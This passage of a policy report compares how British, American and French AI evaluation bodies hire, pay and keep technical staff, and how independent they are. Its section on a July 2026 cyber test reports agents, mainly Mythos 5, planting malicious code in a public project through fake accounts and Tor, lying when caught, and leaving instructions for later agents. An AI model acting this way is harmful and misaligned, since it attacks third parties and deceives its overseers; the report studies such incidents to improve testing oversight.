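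CyberCorps relied mainly on paying for training, and its service obligation probably mattered less than it appears to. Only about 3 percent of the graduates in NSF's calculation had gone into repayment, but most students had applied because they wanted to work for the government. Although the threat of debt may have kept some of them from taking better-paid jobs, it could not make agencies hire them in 2025. The collapse that year suggests that the scheme's success had always depended on agencies having vacancies.

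The Tech Force got its results by selecting candidates centrally and offering them real jobs, without long training or scholarship debt. But selection can be much faster than hiring, and OPM had hundreds of approved candidates when only 10 had started work. The proposed academy was never tested, but its graduates would have depended on the same agencies for jobs.

The French and American naval practice of paying recruits while they train and planning their first posts in advance seems the better model for AI evaluators. Those posts could still be cut. The US federal cuts of 2025 included the dismissal of employees still on probation, and the first members of a new corps would probably be on probation too. A government that wanted to keep them would have to protect their jobs in law and fund them for several years at a time, which would also make it harder to dismiss those who turned out to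 be bad at testing.

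## The UK AI Security Institute: hiring specialists from the open market

AISI is the strongest evidence that a government can assemble a team of AI evaluators without training them first. By June 2026, about two and a half years after its launch, it had more than 100 technical staff with experience in companies, universities and non-profit laboratories. The French nuclear safety service took 12 years to grow from three engineers to 170 staff. AISI grew faster partly because the British civil service relaxed its usual rules on competition and pay. It is much less clear how long its specialists stay. The accident during its tests in July 2026 also raised doubts about how carefully the institute works.

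### From taskforce to institute

The British government created the Frontier AI Taskforce in 2023 with an initial £100 million, and relaunched it as the AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley Park summit that November. By May 2024 the institute had more than 30 technical staff. In November 2024 the institute announced that it and its American counterpart had jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. A two-year training course started at the time of the summit instead would still have had a year left at that point.

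On 14 February 2025, the institute got its present name and a partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* took these changes as a sign that the government was turning towards military uses of frontier AI, which the group considered dangerous because the models are vulnerable to cyberattack. Peter Kyle, then the science secretary, told Parliament that the government still had to consider risks from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them. Because AISI is part of a government department, ministers can change its name and priorities with an announcement, whereas only Congress can change the duties of the director of Naval Reactors.

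AISI's budget is now about £66 million a year. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column, reports that the government gave it £240 million in 2025, which must cover more than three years at that rate. The AI Security Institute's *About* page advertises priority access to more than £1.5 billion of publicly funded computing, but that is the value of national programmes that other researchers also use, so AISI's own share is much smaller. The institute can also give more than £15 million in grants to outside researchers.

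### Appointment by exception

British civil servants normally have to win their posts in a fair and open competition. In 2024 AISI told the Civil Service Commission, which regulates recruitment, that this would not work for the people it wanted to hire. AI specialists expect to start work about a week after applying.

Section 12 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 allows the Civil Service Commission to exempt appointments from open competition if the exemption either meets a need of the civil service or allows somebody to take part in a government employment scheme. AISI's department relied on the first ground. According to the commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026), the department argued that it had to build the team urgently and that the skills "could not be found across government."

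The commission responded by piloting what it calls class approvals. It approved a category of appointments in advance, so AISI could make a small number of them without seeking approval for each candidate. The approval limited the type of role and required technical and behavioural interviews. AISI had to report regularly on how it used the approval, and the commission expanded the pilot once it was satisfied. It has since offered class approvals to other public bodies.

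This system risks favouritism, because a manager who can skip the competition can hire a friend. The interviews and reports reduce this risk, and the commission publishes the exceptions it approves for senior posts (Pay Band 2 and above). Outsiders can't check the more junior appointments in the same way. It is also unclear how many of AISI's staff came through this route, since the institute advertises many of its jobs publicly.

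Appointments by exception are for a fixed period, usually no more than two years. Under the general civil service rules, they do not become permanent when the term ends, so the specialist has to win an open competition, persuade the department to seek an extension, or leave. AISI can therefore hire somebody quickly, but it may have to put them through the slow open competition later, when they know its tests well and an AI company may be trying to recruit them.

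### Interviews, nationality and vetting

Applicants for technical jobs send a CV and a short statement. The AI Security Institute's *Careers* page lists one or two skills assessments, such as a take-home coding test, and two to four interviews, including one with the institute's leaders. This process selects people for their current skills, whereas the Corps des Mines selects for general ability.

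AISI can hire technical staff of almost any nationality and sponsor their visas, which gives it a far larger pool of candidates than Naval Reactors, which accepts only American citizens. For other jobs, AISI must follow the ordinary civil service rules, which require Commonwealth citizenship, settled status or something similar.

Security vetting narrows the pool again. SC clearance usually requires two or more years of recent UK residence according to the careers page, but five according to AISI's job advertisements. The highest level, developed vetting, usually requires at least ten. An engineer from California could therefore get a visa and a job offer but not the clearance for the most sensitive work. AISI can still use such people in the roles that don't require vetting. A corps that recruited British students would have fewer of these problems, because most recruits would have lived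 in the UK long enough by the time they finished training.

### What AISI pays

AISI tops up an ordinary-looking civil service salary with a technical allowance. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier Research Engineer, Security*, an advertisement that closed on 19 July 2026, sets out the full scale:

| Level | Base salary | Technical allowance | Total pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £65,000–£75,000 |
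| 4 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £85,000–£95,000 |
| 5 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £105,000–£115,000 |
| 6 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £125,000–£135,000 |
| 7 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £145,000 |

If the base salary is close to what a civil servant of the same grade would earn elsewhere, the allowance adds at least 63 percent to that salary at the bottom of the scale and 94 percent at the top. The scale is separate from the one the government uses for its other digital specialists. AISI pays 28.97 percent of the base salary into a pension, about £21,600 a year at level 7, but the allowance does not count towards the pension.

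These are high salaries for public servants. A French mining engineer in the lowest grade earns roughly £60,000 on average, less than AISI's most junior technical staff. But AI companies pay much more than AISI. In 2025 Anthropic advertised research engineering jobs in London at over £200,000, not counting shares, and pay has probably risen since. AISI's top salary is more than a quarter below that, and the gap is much larger for people whose shares have gained value.

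AISI's budget would allow it to pay more. A hundred specialists at the middle of level 5 would cost about £13 million a year including pension contributions, or a fifth of the budget. Raising their salaries by half would add £5.5 million. The mix of levels is unknown, and the budget also has to cover grants and other staff. But civil service pay policy seems to be a bigger obstacle than money, and a corps would face the same policy unless it had its own pay scale, as French engineers do.

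The allowance also makes it harder to build a career across government. A level 7 specialist who moved to an ordinary civil service post on the same base salary would lose almost half their pay. Members of the Corps des Mines often move between ministries, but an AISI engineer who wanted to move would earn much more at a company than elsewhere in government.

### How long people stay

AISI does not appear to publish its staff turnover or how many staff have left for AI companies. This is a serious gap in the case for open-market hiring, because a corps should have its greatest advantage in retention. The institute is also too young to provide good evidence. Someone who joined the taskforce in mid-2023 would have served only about three and a half years by the end of 2026, while French mining engineers who leave for business mostly do so after 6 to 12 years.

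How many people AISI needs to recruit depends heavily on how long its technical staff stay. It would have to replace about 50 of every 100 each year if they stayed for two years on average, but 20 if they stayed for five. Each new evaluator also needs time to learn how the institute's tests work, even if they arrive with excellent general skills.

More is known about AISI's leaders, who have changed often. In June 2026 its website named Adam Beaumont, formerly the chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, as interim director, Jade Leung as chief technology officer and Geoffrey Irving as chief scientist. By the end of November none of them held those jobs. Beaumont's appointment was only interim, and Leung had not left entirely. According to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), she gave up her full-time posts for personal reasons,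 became vice-chair and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University. Even so, an institute that loses three senior leaders from their posts within six months needs good people ready to replace them.

Leung had also been the prime minister's adviser on AI, so the testers lost a direct link to the prime minister when she left full-time work. The government said it would appoint a new adviser in due course.

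Not everyone who leaves AISI joins an AI company. According to RAND's staff profile *Antony Declercq*, AISI's former head of institutional strategy now studies the governance of frontier AI at RAND Europe. He may be as useful to the public there as he was in government. But he worked on policy, so his case provides little evidence about what happens to machine learning engineers.

AISI offers some benefits that are hard for a company to match. Staff can test models from several competing developers before release, publish their work and choose research without worrying about a product. They also get five days a year for learning and money for conferences. These benefits probably explain why AISI recruits so well at lower pay. They may do less to keep an engineer who has already done this work and now has children or a mortgage.

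### Influence in government and on companies

AISI's findings have reached ministers quickly. On 15 April 2026, a week after Anthropic announced its Mythos model, the British government warned business leaders that AI was changing the threat from hackers. Its *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* (2026) relied on AISI's finding that Mythos was substantially better at attacking computer systems than earlier models. That finding gave officials a stronger reason to write than Anthropic's word alone would have.

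On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham drew on AISI's advice to give a parliamentary committee a much broader warning. He said the institute believed, though with great uncertainty, that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them." He was quoting the previous day's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, by AISI's new directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026). His office published the letter the same day. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that the institute also saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

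The letter's main claim is a forecast that no single test can confirm, so Burnham has to trust the judgement of the people who made it. His proposed response, an agreement among the G20 countries in November 2027, is also far from a rule that any company must follow.

AISI also has influence abroad. Since December 2025 it has coordinated an international network on the science of AI evaluation. The network has ten members, including the US, the EU, Canada, Kenya and Singapore, according to Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026). AISI researchers have also published a large study of AI persuasion in *Science*, which suggests that academic experts take their work seriously.

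Evidence that AISI has changed the models themselves comes mostly from the companies. OpenAI said in September 2025 that the institute had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in the safeguards of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and that some had led to fixes. This is a good sign, because red-teaming is most useful when the company fixes the weaknesses that red-teamers find. But a company also benefits from telling customers that a government has examined its product. It can choose which findings to credit, and neither customers nor Parliament can see whether it ignored the others.

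### The limits of voluntary access

In June 2026 a British minister boasted to the House of Lords that AISI was one of a handful of organisations with early access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Three months later Anthropic did not give the institute its next model, Mythos 5.1, and said that only certain American organisations had it.

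By then the White House had asked that American agencies test new models first. A senior American official defended the request by saying that the companies were American and that the government wanted to secure its own systems before allies saw the models. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* also reports the reply from AISI's director, Henry de Zoete. He told a parliamentary committee that the institute still had early access to some of the most capable models and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release.

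The Trump administration reversed its request in October, according to a Telegraph report summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). That month Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* quotes him admitting that a country reliant on somebody else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome."

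A corps would not have received Mythos 5.1 any sooner, because it would still have had to wait for an American company to send the model, however experienced and independent its engineers were. Open-market hiring may even help under a voluntary system, since de Zoete attributes AISI's access to "trusted relationships", and a company is more likely to trust evaluators its own researchers know and respect.

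Ministers have so far shown little interest in replacing the voluntary system. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether AISI would get statutory powers, the government replied that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). That makes sense for an AI tool that reads X-rays, which a medical regulator can judge, but it works less well for a frontier model that could help with a cyberattack as soon as a company releases it. Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked in September 2026 whether the companies' voluntary commitments were still enough.

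### The July 2026 test

The best evidence about AISI's own safeguards is the hacking exercise of 25 to 28 July 2026, in which AI agents acted against real people. The agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* attributes 17 to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

In one run, Mythos 5 got several steps into an attempt to insert malicious code into a public software project before anyone noticed. It created several accounts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and hid its location with the anonymising network Tor. It disguised the code as a bug fix and used another false identity to vouch for it. When a real user raised the alarm, the agent denied wrongdoing and replaced the code with a new malicious version, claiming to have corrected an accident. In other runs, Mythos 5 left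 instructions online so that later agents could reuse its accounts, and some of them did.

AISI discovered this on the last day, when its security monitoring picked up unusual traffic to Tor. Nobody had been watching the agents in real time, and the software maintainer who rejected the code did not know that he was limiting the effects of a mistake in a government test.

Thubron points out in *Anthropic AI went rogue during a cyber test* that AISI had deliberately allowed internet access to see what the models could do at full strength, so the agents had not broken out of anything. There was a case for this, because real attackers use the internet and an isolated model may seem less dangerous than it is. But OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI hosting site Hugging Face earlier the same month, which should have made any evaluator more cautious about connected agents. It is unclear how much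 AISI knew about that attack when its own tests began.

AISI had some of the best cyber specialists in government, so the failure probably had more to do with how it organised the work than with a lack of skill. The advertisement for a security engineer, which closed six days before the tests started, hints at this. The job included developing ways to detect problems in model evaluations and writing plans for responding to them. The advertisement also described a team that preferred "enablement over gatekeeping" and existed to help researchers move fast. The institute calls itself a startup in the government, and its speed is one of its main advantages over a corps, but working like a startup is more dangerous when the model being tested can attack third parties.

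A corps with the discipline of Naval Reactors might have been more careful, but instructors in that programme cheated, which shows that long service does not guarantee good procedures. A separate safety officer with the power to stop a test would have helped AISI more directly, and the institute could appoint one without creating a corps.

Other experts drew stricter conclusions. In the *NCSC statement in response to recent incidents resulting from frontier AI evaluations*, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), responded to that summer's incidents by calling for real-time oversight and warning against "relying on detection alone after the fact". In October, 420 scientists went further in *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026). They wanted anyone who develops or tests a model with hacking skills to start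 by disconnecting it from the internet, and an international body to record containment failures. Disconnection would have prevented the July accident but made the test less realistic.

AISI handled the aftermath well. It published its mistakes, added live monitoring and tighter network controls, and searched about 40,000 old transcripts for similar behaviour. Within three months, it had also produced research on the accident. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the test in simulation to find out why the agent had attacked real people. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on poor grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly. Few governments could have done this study, and AISI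 could do it because it had hired experienced researchers.

### Do the staff share the companies' outlook?

Critics of open-market hiring worry that people from AI companies will judge those companies too kindly. Leung used to lead a team at OpenAI. Irving and Chris Summerfield, AISI's research director, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. AISI also has a research agreement with Google DeepMind, whose models it tests. Even an honest evaluator may regard a risky practice as normal because everyone did it at their last job, or choose tests for the dangers their old colleagues talked about most.

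MPs have already objected to moves from government to AI companies. Matt Clifford, a former adviser to the prime minister on AI, took a senior lobbying job at Anthropic in 2026 while chairing ARIA, a public research funding agency. Onwurah called this "a clear conflict of interest" in the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), and Clifford later resigned from ARIA. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, asked whether the government would review its rules on such moves. Clifford was not on AISI's staff, but the institute's engineers have skills that Anthropic would value at least as much as his.

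The government itself largely lacked the necessary skill in 2024, and the Civil Service Commission accepted this. The usual argument that nobody outside the frontier companies has it is less convincing for the country as a whole. Beaumont came from an intelligence agency, AISI's former research director Yarin Gal is an Oxford professor, and the institute has hired outside security specialists to help build its tests. For elicitation, though, recent experience at a frontier company must be very useful, because that is where most people learn how to get the best out of a new model.

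AISI's published work also gives the critics less support than they might expect. The institute has reported cheating by models from several developers, described in detail how an Anthropic model deceived a real person, and told the prime minister that the industry's safety techniques have significant limitations. Staff who wanted to please their former employers would be unlikely to write this. Bias in the institute's choice of tests would be harder to detect, because an outside reviewer would need to know which tests it had rejected.

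The lack of an alternative pool justifies hiring from companies now, but it does not show that a government should always do so. AISI has begun to train some of its own people. In its July advertisement, it accepted good software engineers with little background in security and promised to mentor them while they learned. These recruits have no service obligation, however, so an AI company can hire them as soon as they are good at the job.

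## The US testing centre: pay, hiring rules and political control

The US government's AI testing centre has respected specialists but little money, and no company has to follow its advice. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a part of the Commerce Department that develops technical standards and doesn't regulate AI companies. Its head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on making models behave as intended. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that its technical staff are widely thought to be among the strongest in Washington. But the centre lost two directors between April and July 2026, and the White House then took closer control of it. Some of the centre's problems come from hiring rules that a trained corps could partly avoid, but others come from Congress and the president.

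### Three names since 2023

President Biden created the centre in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards" (MeriTalk, *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand*).

Most of the centre's work stayed the same after it was renamed. It continued to make voluntary agreements with AI companies and to test whether models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. It also had to look for hidden weaknesses in foreign models and to oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other governments. Defending American companies against foreign regulation fits badly with testing their models, because it gives the centre a reason to avoid embarrassing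 them.

By December 2025 the president's AI Action Plan had given the centre 17 tasks. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* invited software engineers, AI researchers, cyber specialists and biologists to apply, and offered them offices in San Francisco as well as Washington. Some could join as federal employees and others as guest researchers or through non-profit organisations.

In September 2026 President Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to stop using the term "artificial intelligence" (Tom's Hardware, *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). By 12 October the centre had its latest name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

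### A budget of $10 million

Congress gave the centre $10 million for the 2026 financial year, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* (2026). The centre also has a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from the Technology Modernization Fund, which normally helps agencies replace old computer systems. With half of the loan, it has about $15 million to spend in 2026.

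Published comparisons with AISI differ over whether the centre's funding includes the loan. In July, Transformer included it and reported that AISI had almost six times the centre's funding. In November, Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* left it out and put the centre's budget at about an eighth of AISI's. AISI's £66 million a year is worth about $88 million at $1.33 to the pound, which is 5.9 times the centre's $15 million with the loan and 8.8 times its $10 million without it. The Associated Press may have used a slightly lower British figure, such as AISI's £240 million settlement spread over four years. Transformer's ratio is the better guide to what the two bodies can spend this year, but the loan is temporary.

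AISI also has more than three times as many staff as the American centre. If this refers to AISI's technical staff, of whom there were just over 100 in June, the American centre has roughly 30 people. That would fit its $10 million budget, which would pay for 28 specialists at $350,000 each, including overheads.

### Federal pay and hiring rules

The law caps pay for most federal civil servants, and the cap was $195,200 in 2025. The Institute for Progress (IFP) budgets that salary for a technical specialist at the centre. AISI's top technical salary of £145,000 is worth about $193,000, so the cap can't explain why AISI has grown so much larger than the centre. But a limit at this level probably hurts the American centre more, because AI companies pay more in San Francisco than in London. It is unclear whether the centre has any of the 400 national security posts that can pay up to $400,000.

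Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House committee in July that the centre needed to attract talented people for tours of duty. He admitted that testing experts could easily earn more in the private sector. The US Tech Force already recruits engineers on these terms, but mostly for other work.

An agency that wants to hire an outside specialist quickly must use one of several special hiring authorities, which are legal exceptions to the normal competition. The Institute for Law & AI studied the three most promising. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a university or non-profit organisation can lend an employee to the government and share the cost, but an AI company cannot. An agency can take somebody from a company as an expert or consultant, but that person may not do work that regular employees already do, which could rule out much of the testing at a testing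 centre. The third, Schedule A, allows a wider range of work, but nobody else can share the cost, so the specialist usually has to accept a large pay cut.

Even these faster routes routinely take three to six months, while AISI's candidates expect to wait about a week. Hiring managers often know too little about AI to judge candidates, and agencies may compete for the same few people without realising it.

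Specialists who need classified information must then wait for security clearance. "Secret" clearance typically takes several months, and "top secret" clearance with access to intelligence can take six months to more than a year. Only American citizens can get these clearances, which excludes many AI experts who live in the United States. Past drug use can disqualify others or discourage them from applying, and the Institute for Law & AI considers this a particular problem in Silicon Valley.

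Company shares create another obstacle. AI companies pay a large part of staff salaries in shares, and federal criminal law forbids officials to work on a matter that would directly affect their own finances. An agency can waive this rule if an official's financial interest is too small to affect their judgement. Former officials may never represent a company before the government on a specific matter in which they played a substantial part, and a test of that company's model would probably count. They could still work for the company as engineers.

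### An engineer with unvested shares

Suppose an engineer at a privately held AI company earns $350,000 a year. She owns $500,000 of the company's shares, and another $500,000 will vest, or become hers, over the next two years if she stays. The centre offers her a two-year post at $195,200 a year.

| Over two years, before tax | Stays at the company | Joins the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Salary | $700,000 | $390,400 |
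| Shares that vest | $500,000 | none |
| Total | $1,200,000 | $390,400 |

She would give up about $810,000, or two thirds of her income. If the company's value doubled, she would give up $1.3 million.

As long as she keeps the shares she already owns in her old employer, she can't test its models. She might not be able to test a rival's either, because a bad result for the rival could make her shares more valuable. She could sell them, and the law lets officials who have to sell for this reason postpone the capital gains tax. But shares in a private company can be hard to sell, and the company may have to approve the buyer.

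Her employer might offer to keep her job open and let her remaining shares vest while she is away. She would lose much less money, but she would have a growing stake in one of the companies whose models the centre tests. The law also bars private employers from topping up an official's salary for government work, and lawyers would have to decide whether the vesting shares broke that rule.

Even if she sold everything, federal ethics rules would normally keep her away from her old employer's models, the ones she understands best, for the first year, unless the centre decided it needed her badly enough to make an exception. If she needed top secret clearance, and hiring took four months while clearance took twelve, she would also spend her first eight months without access to the most sensitive material. When she looked for another job towards the end of the post, she would have to stop working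 on a company's models as soon as she began negotiating with it.

The centre might therefore get little more than a year of unrestricted work from a two-year post. It could relax some of the rules for her, but they protect against conflicts of interest, such as an evaluator with half a million dollars in OpenAI shares deciding whether OpenAI's next model is safe.

### Two directors and a halt to publication

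The centre's political troubles worsened after Collin Burns, a respected former Anthropic researcher, became its director in April 2026. The White House removed him four days after he started. Transformer links this partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. If that is right, experience at a frontier company had become a political liability for an evaluator as well as a possible conflict of interest.

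Burns's successor, Chris Fall, who had worked at the Energy Department during Trump's first term, resigned in July after three months. Nobody gave a reason, according to *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned* (Collins, 2026). The Commerce Department named Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, as acting director, according to *Who is Arvind Raman?* (Financial Express, 2026). Raman also runs NIST, so he can give the centre only part of his time. He was still in charge in early November, and the department had not found a permanent director.

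The centre also became more secretive. In May the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about agreements to test models from xAI, Google and Microsoft. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order on the security of advanced AI, which required the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cyber defence agency to create a classified process for measuring how well models could carry out cyberattacks. The NSA's director would decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. A week later, the Wall Street Journal reported that the administration was restricting the centre. The centre had to stop publishing its assessments of models the same month.

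Secrecy has some justification, because a detailed report on a model's hacking skills might help an attacker. Senator Ted Budd (2026), a Republican, accepted the need to protect national security but asked the White House to let the centre publish whatever it safely could. He pointed out that its public reports had warned American businesses about security flaws in models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company. Outside researchers had also built on its work.

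Despite the halt, the centre published details in July of its joint assessment with AISI of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. The best American models did much better than Kimi K3. The administration may have been more willing to release results that favoured American companies, but one report is too little evidence to be sure.

The centre's advice also seems to have had little influence that summer. In June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Transformer reports that the centre seems to have tested the model only days earlier and that Fall received a briefing on its abilities. But the decision resulted from a struggle among people close to the president, including his chief of staff, the Treasury secretary and the investor David Sacks. When the White House later helped reopen access to the models, the same people and their allies again did most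 of the arguing.

Transformer also compared the safety reports that OpenAI and Anthropic published with their models. The reports for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that AISI found and none that the American centre found. The centre may have given its findings to the companies privately, so the comparison may be unfair. Still, the comparison suggests that AISI was more useful to American companies than their own government's testers were, or at least more visible.

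### Reporting to the White House

In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) attributes this to The Information, a technology news site. Six months earlier, around the time Burns lost his job, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre, according to the same report. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department and wanted the centre's leaders closer to the people making decisions about AI.

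The Associated Press described a looser arrangement in November. Two former officials said the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. It is unclear whether the three officials had moved.

Critics fear that the White House will change or suppress findings that embarrass AI companies. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, sees a wider effort to treat model safety as a national security matter, which officials can decide in secret. He thinks that this neglects risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights, and that the government should explain such decisions in public.

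Others argue that closer ties to Trump could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The events of June offer some support for this argument. The centre had tested the model, but its staff worked several levels below the people who decided what to do about it. An evaluator with direct access to the president's advisers might have had more influence.

That influence would depend, however, on who held the jobs in the White House. In November the administration replaced Cairncross with Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer. Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages* cites an unnamed person familiar with the change, who said that Trump thought Cairncross lacked the credentials for the job. Cairncross was one of the two men the centre's officials were supposed to report to, and he had left within about six weeks of the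 plan becoming public.

A testing centre can have access to the White House and remain independent if the law protects both. The director of Naval Reactors, for example, has direct access to the Secretary of the Navy and the Secretary of Energy, and serves an eight-year term. The US testing centre's staff have moved closer to political leaders without gaining comparable protection.

### More money and a place in law

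Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has tried to write the centre into law. In January, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*, he argued that it was unhealthy for each new administration to create its own agency. Kratsios supported him but wanted the centre to concentrate on technical standards. By July, when Kratsios spoke about recruiting people for tours of duty, he was giving much more weight to testing.

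Obernolte's bill, H.R. 9363, would authorise $20 million a year for the centre. That would double its regular budget but still pay for fewer than 60 specialists. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously in late June (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). An authorisation only permits spending, so Congress would have to provide the money separately each year.

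Obernolte himself thinks the centre will need close to $100 million a year. He proposed that amount in an amendment but withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know the right figure. Transformer's sources attribute the lower sum to a House rule that prevented the committee from going above $20 million. His separate draft, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million, move the centre out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, and have it license private organisations to audit AI models. Companies would need an auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations.

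The Institute for Progress recommends at least $84 million a year and 184 staff. It estimates $350,000 for each specialist, so the staff would cost up to $64 million, leaving $20 million or more for computing and contracts. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, suggested $50–100 million. These estimates are fairly close, and both are several times the centre's current funding.

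IFP thinks autonomy matters more than size. It wants the centre to have a direct line to a senior official in the White House or cabinet, and to station its own staff inside AI companies, much as Naval Reactors does at shipyards. It also wants the centre to pay for some of the companies' safety research, for example by subsidising computing time. That could produce useful research, but the centre would be funding projects at companies whose models it has to judge.

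It is harder to say whether the centre should leave the Commerce Department. H.R. 9363 would only require a study of moving it out of NIST. Some members of Congress have considered moving it to the Department of Energy, War or State, because the Commerce Department exists to promote economic growth and may be reluctant to delay a profitable product. The Energy Department also has supercomputers and long experience in national security. IFP would rather keep the centre where it is, near NIST's laboratories and the offices that handle semiconductors and export controls. A protected term would be a more direct remedy than a move, which would not have protected Burns because the president controls all of these departments.

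A competing bill, the American AI Security Act, would give the most sensitive testing to the NSA. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced it on 10 November. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* explains that companies would have to give the NSA access to their most powerful models before release. The agency would have 30 days to review each one and could take 30 more. Companies would generally have to carry out its recommendations. Neither AISI nor the American centre has that power. But if the government missed the deadline, the company could release the model anyway, so a shortage of evaluators could mean that dangerous models are released without a finished review.

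The prospects for all these bills are uncertain. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and take control in January 2027, when any bill that has not passed must start again. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that voters cared a great deal about AI but that the shape of any legislation is still unclear. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) expects support from both parties for rules on frontier models, although a Republican president could block them. H.R. 9363 may be easier to revive than most, because the senior Democrat on the science committee wanted to give the centre more money than the bill would.

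### Surge hiring

The Institute for Law & AI assumes that the government will never have enough AI specialists on its permanent staff, because hiring hundreds of them at competitive salaries would cost too much and the most current knowledge will usually be in AI companies. Its study therefore proposes surge hiring, which means bringing outside experts into government within days or weeks of a crisis.

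Its most ambitious proposal is a national AI reserve corps. Unlike members of a state technical corps, reservists would keep their ordinary jobs. The government would vet them and give them security clearance in advance, and they would train together regularly. In an emergency, they would join the government for a short time, with pay and job protection similar to those of military reservists. The study also suggests keeping contractors on call, letting companies lend staff under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, and hiring recruiters who understand AI.

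A reserve would suit an emergency such as the theft of a frontier model or an AI agent that spreads across computer networks. It would avoid most of the delay for hiring and clearance, and reservists would keep their skills up to date by using them every day. A reserve would suit routine testing before release less well, because somebody has to maintain the tests, remember what went wrong last time and be available whenever a company finishes a model.

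Conflicts of interest would also be worst when the government most needed help. After an incident like the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July, the people who best understood the model would be OpenAI's employees, who would own shares in the company and whom OpenAI would want working on its own response. The government could call on reservists from rival companies instead, but those reservists would know less about the model and might benefit from OpenAI's embarrassment.

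### What a trained corps would change

A corps that recruited students would avoid most of the difficulties in the engineer's case. A 22-year-old recruit has no unvested shares to give up and no former employer whose models are off limits. The government could complete the security clearance during training, when the delay would matter much less. If Congress gave the corps the power, it could then move members between agencies without recruiting them again each time. Members would also have no history at Anthropic that a hostile White House could hold against them, though an administration that wanted to remove somebody could find another reason.

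The pay ceiling would still apply unless Congress exempted the corps. Low pay would do less harm at first, since new graduates have less to give up. But as the evaluators gained skill, AI companies would start offering them jobs. Those offers would also bring back conflicts of interest, even for evaluators who own no shares.

A corps would worsen the centre's funding shortage for several years. The centre's regular budget barely covers the staff it seems to have now, so Congress would have to pay for the trainees as well. Better training also would not have given the centre any authority over companies or let it publish its findings in June.

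A technical corps could either strengthen or weaken the testing centre's political independence. Permanent civil servants are usually harder to dismiss than people on short contracts, and a corps with members at the NSA, the Energy Department and the testing centre would keep its expertise if a president sidelined one of those institutions. But if told to suppress a result, a young evaluator who still owes the government four years of service, or a large repayment, would find it much harder to resign than an experienced engineer from industry who can quickly find another job.

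## France's AI evaluation institute and the European AI Office

France has had state technical corps for more than two centuries, but it set up an AI evaluation institute over a year later than Britain did. The Institut national pour l'évaluation et la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle (INESIA) began in January 2025 as a federation of four existing organisations, with no power over AI companies. The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act, has had strong powers over frontier models since August 2026. It has no corps to draw on, and only about 35 to 40 of its staff work on the most advanced models.

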